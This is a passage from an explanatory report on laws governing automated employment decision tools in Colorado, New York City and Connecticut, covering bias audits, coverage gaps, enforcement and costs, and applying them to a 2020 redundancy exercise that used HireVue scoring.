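Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law requires transparency and documentation, and gives people certain rights, when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about them. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Ordinary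 discrimination law still applies, but workers can usually use it only after they have been harmed.

"Materially influence" is a lower threshold than "solely" or "primarily", the words in California's SB 947. An interview worth 25% of the marks could easily meet it, especially if interview scores vary widely. Colorado's law is not limited to facial analysis, so it also covers text-only scores. Proskauer's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* names hiring, promotion, pay and performance management as decisions employers should check. It does not mention redundancy, though choosing who keeps a job would probably count.

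### What a New York bias audit calculates

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. Before using an automated employment decision tool, an employer needs an independent bias audit of the tool from the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. A tool that scores candidates with a machine-learning model can fall under the law, whatever type of data the model uses.

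The city's rules, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, set out what the auditor has to calculate. If the tool selects people or puts them into groups, the auditor works out the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that it selects or places in each group. If the tool gives a score, the auditor uses a scoring rate:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median for everyone / all people in the group

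A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. The auditor must also calculate this ratio for combined groups, such as Hispanic women. The audit does not cover age or disability.

Comparing pass rates at the median score can make a tool look fairer than it is in use. Suppose two groups of equal size have average scores that differ by 0.28 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 56% of the higher-scoring group and 44% of the other group score above the median. The published ratio is then 0.80, which just reaches the four-fifths threshold. But if an employer interviews only applicants who reach a stricter cut score, one that 10% of the higher-scoring group and 5.9% of the other group reach, the ratio falls to 0.59.

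An employer may also use a tool whose published ratio is far below 0.80, because the city sets no pass mark. It could then face a discrimination claim, with the ratio on its website as part of the evidence. The rules exclude transcription software from the definition, so nobody has to audit the speech recognition separately. Figures for broad racial categories can hide how speech recognition affects people with strong accents.

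### How employers fall outside the New York law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets the definition only if the employer relies exclusively on its output, weighs the output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on people's judgement or other factors.

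In the earlier example, the interview accounted for 88% of the differences between people's totals, but it would not meet the second test because the manager's ratings carried more marks, so the law would probably not apply. The law would cover an employer that gave the interview 30% of the marks and seven other criteria 10% each, even if everybody got nearly the same interview score.

The interview could have counted for more than any other criterion even if, as Estée Lauder stated, other evidence formed "the majority" of its assessment. For example, an interview worth 40% would outweigh each of two other criteria worth 30%, although together they would make up 60% of the marks.

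The law also covers only hiring and promotion. It does not apply when an employer scores its staff and dismisses those with the lowest scores, but it may apply if the employer abolishes the posts and tells the same people to apply for new ones, because they become candidates. It makes little sense for an employee's protection to depend on which procedure the employer uses.

The city's rules do not require an employer to provide another selection process to candidates who receive the notice, although DLA Piper describes a right to opt out by requesting one. Other laws may require an accommodation for disabled candidates.

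### Connecticut's layoff notices

The governor of Connecticut signed SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). The law covers employees as well as applicants. Its duties to notify people about automated employment tools start in October 2027, but another duty has applied since 1 October 2026. The National Law Review reports that an employer that carries out a mass layoff or closes a plant must tell the state's labour department whether the layoffs are related to its use of AI or another technological change.

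This applies only to layoffs that meet a federal size test. In general, the employer must have at least 100 employees and lay off at least 50 people at a single site. Laying off two or three make-up artists at each of 30 shops would not normally qualify.

The wording seems aimed at jobs that AI has replaced. Suppose an employer closes counters because customers have stopped coming, then uses interview scores to choose whom to dismiss. The employer could argue that falling sales caused the layoffs and that AI only affected who was chosen. A careful employer would disclose the scores anyway, but a court might not find that the law required it. In any case, the notice goes to the state, so an employee may never hear of it.

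### Whether anyone enforces the New York law

*Null Compliance* is the best evidence on what employers did after New York's law took effect. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers that had open jobs in the city at the time, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The researchers also asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

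About 5% of those employers had posted an audit. The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law, because many may not have used automated tools or may have decided that their tools didn't meet the city's definition. If 5% of the employers used covered tools, nearly all of them complied. If 20% did, about 53 employers needed an audit and only about a quarter of them had one that the students could find. An outsider can't tell which situation is the real one, and *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem.

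Most of the audits reported impact ratios above the four-fifths threshold. This may mean that the tools were fair by that measure, or that employers with bad results stopped using the tool or found a reason the law did not apply to them.

Metaxa and colleagues (2025) later collected every public audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all. They had great difficulty finding the audits, saving them and extracting data from them. Employers post audits on their own websites, so a rejected applicant has to know where to look.

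The agency responsible, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mostly on complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and had received no new money for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also said the department had not received many complaints, but few people can complain about a missing audit if nobody has told them about the tool.

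The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper, three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had checked the public postings of 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Those were not proven violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few difficult cases. The department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

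Mills reports that the department has started its own investigations since January 2026 and issued its first real fines, but names no company and gives no amounts. Mills also cites Connecticut's law by the number of Colorado's, so anyone who needs to rely on the claim about fines should confirm it with the city.

The change is still plausible. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC and has more staff and money than Mayuga had. The law firm tells clients to list any automated employment decision tools they use.

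The penalty is up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool for thirty days could therefore cost up to $44,000, before any penalties for missing notices. A large employer could afford that, but an audit would probably cost less.

### Applying the later rules to 2020

None of these newer rules applied to the MAC redundancies. The table shows what might have happened if each had been in force where the women worked.

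| Rule | Would it have covered the exercise? | What might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions | Only if the software inferred emotions from faces or voices | MAC would have had to turn that part off |
| California's AB 1883 | Only if the software predicted emotional states, perhaps including from words | The same |
| Maryland's consent rule | Perhaps, if reapplying made the women applicants and the software created facial templates | A signed waiver |
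| EU high-risk duties | Yes | Advance notice, a trained overseer, logs and an explanation |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Probably, if the score materially influenced the result | More information about the tool, and records of its use |
| New York's Local Law 144 | Perhaps, if the women counted as candidates and the score outweighed every other criterion | Ten business days' notice and a published audit by sex and race |
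| Connecticut's layoff notice | Probably not, unless one site lost at least 50 jobs | A notice to the state, not to the women |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems would have helped most. Anthea expected a person to mark her recording, and a plain notice would have corrected that. Lizzie's appeal might have produced a better explanation than one sentence about data points. MAC would also have needed to check whether HireVue's instructions allowed the software to be used in redundancy decisions, which might have stopped the plan before anyone recorded an answer.

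The bans on emotion recognition would probably have made the least difference, even though they look most relevant to the headlines about facial analysis. With those bans in place, the tool would still have scored the women's words.

None of the rules in the table would have forbidden MAC to use a text-only score to choose whom to dismiss. Their main effect would have been to give the women more information, some of which a British employee can already get through a data request.

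### Do the rules cost more than they protect?

Employers have a serious argument against these laws. An audit or a risk assessment costs about the same however many people are being assessed. If it cost $20,000, that would be $2 each for 10,000 applicants but nearly $1,700 each for twelve employees. A company that recruits in several states also has to deal with a different definition of a covered tool in each.

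Some employers will respond to the law by dropping the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that this happened in New York, even though nobody was enforcing the law. If those employers went back to unstructured interviews, which nobody has to audit, their applicants may have been assessed less accurately. In that case, the law had a downside and gave applicants little protection.

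The same concern helped to end Colorado's original law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected the law to lead companies to avoid doing business in the state. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the replacement as a repeal of significant parts of a law about access to jobs, housing and health care. Because the original never took effect, nobody can show that companies would have left or that the duty would have prevented any discrimination.

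Some of the objections are exaggerated. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) warned that AB 1883 would severely restrain safety and productivity tools. According to HR Dive, the bill did not restrict most workplace surveillance and allowed tools that ensure safety. A vendor that already scores only transcripts can comply at almost no cost.

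Audits need not be so expensive either. In New York, a vendor can commission one audit for many customers. An employer may rely on other employers' data if it has never used the tool or has contributed its own data to the audit. In Connecticut, a court can consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers a further incentive to test.

New York's law deserves much of the criticism, mainly for its design. Employers decide for themselves whether it applies, and the audit leaves out age, disability and dismissals. Compliance would be much easier to check if the law also covered tools that have a large effect on the outcome and required employers to register their audits in one place. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

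The cost argument is much weaker for redundancies than for mass recruitment. A manager with twelve staff who finds the audit too expensive can skip the video interview and use the company's existing records.
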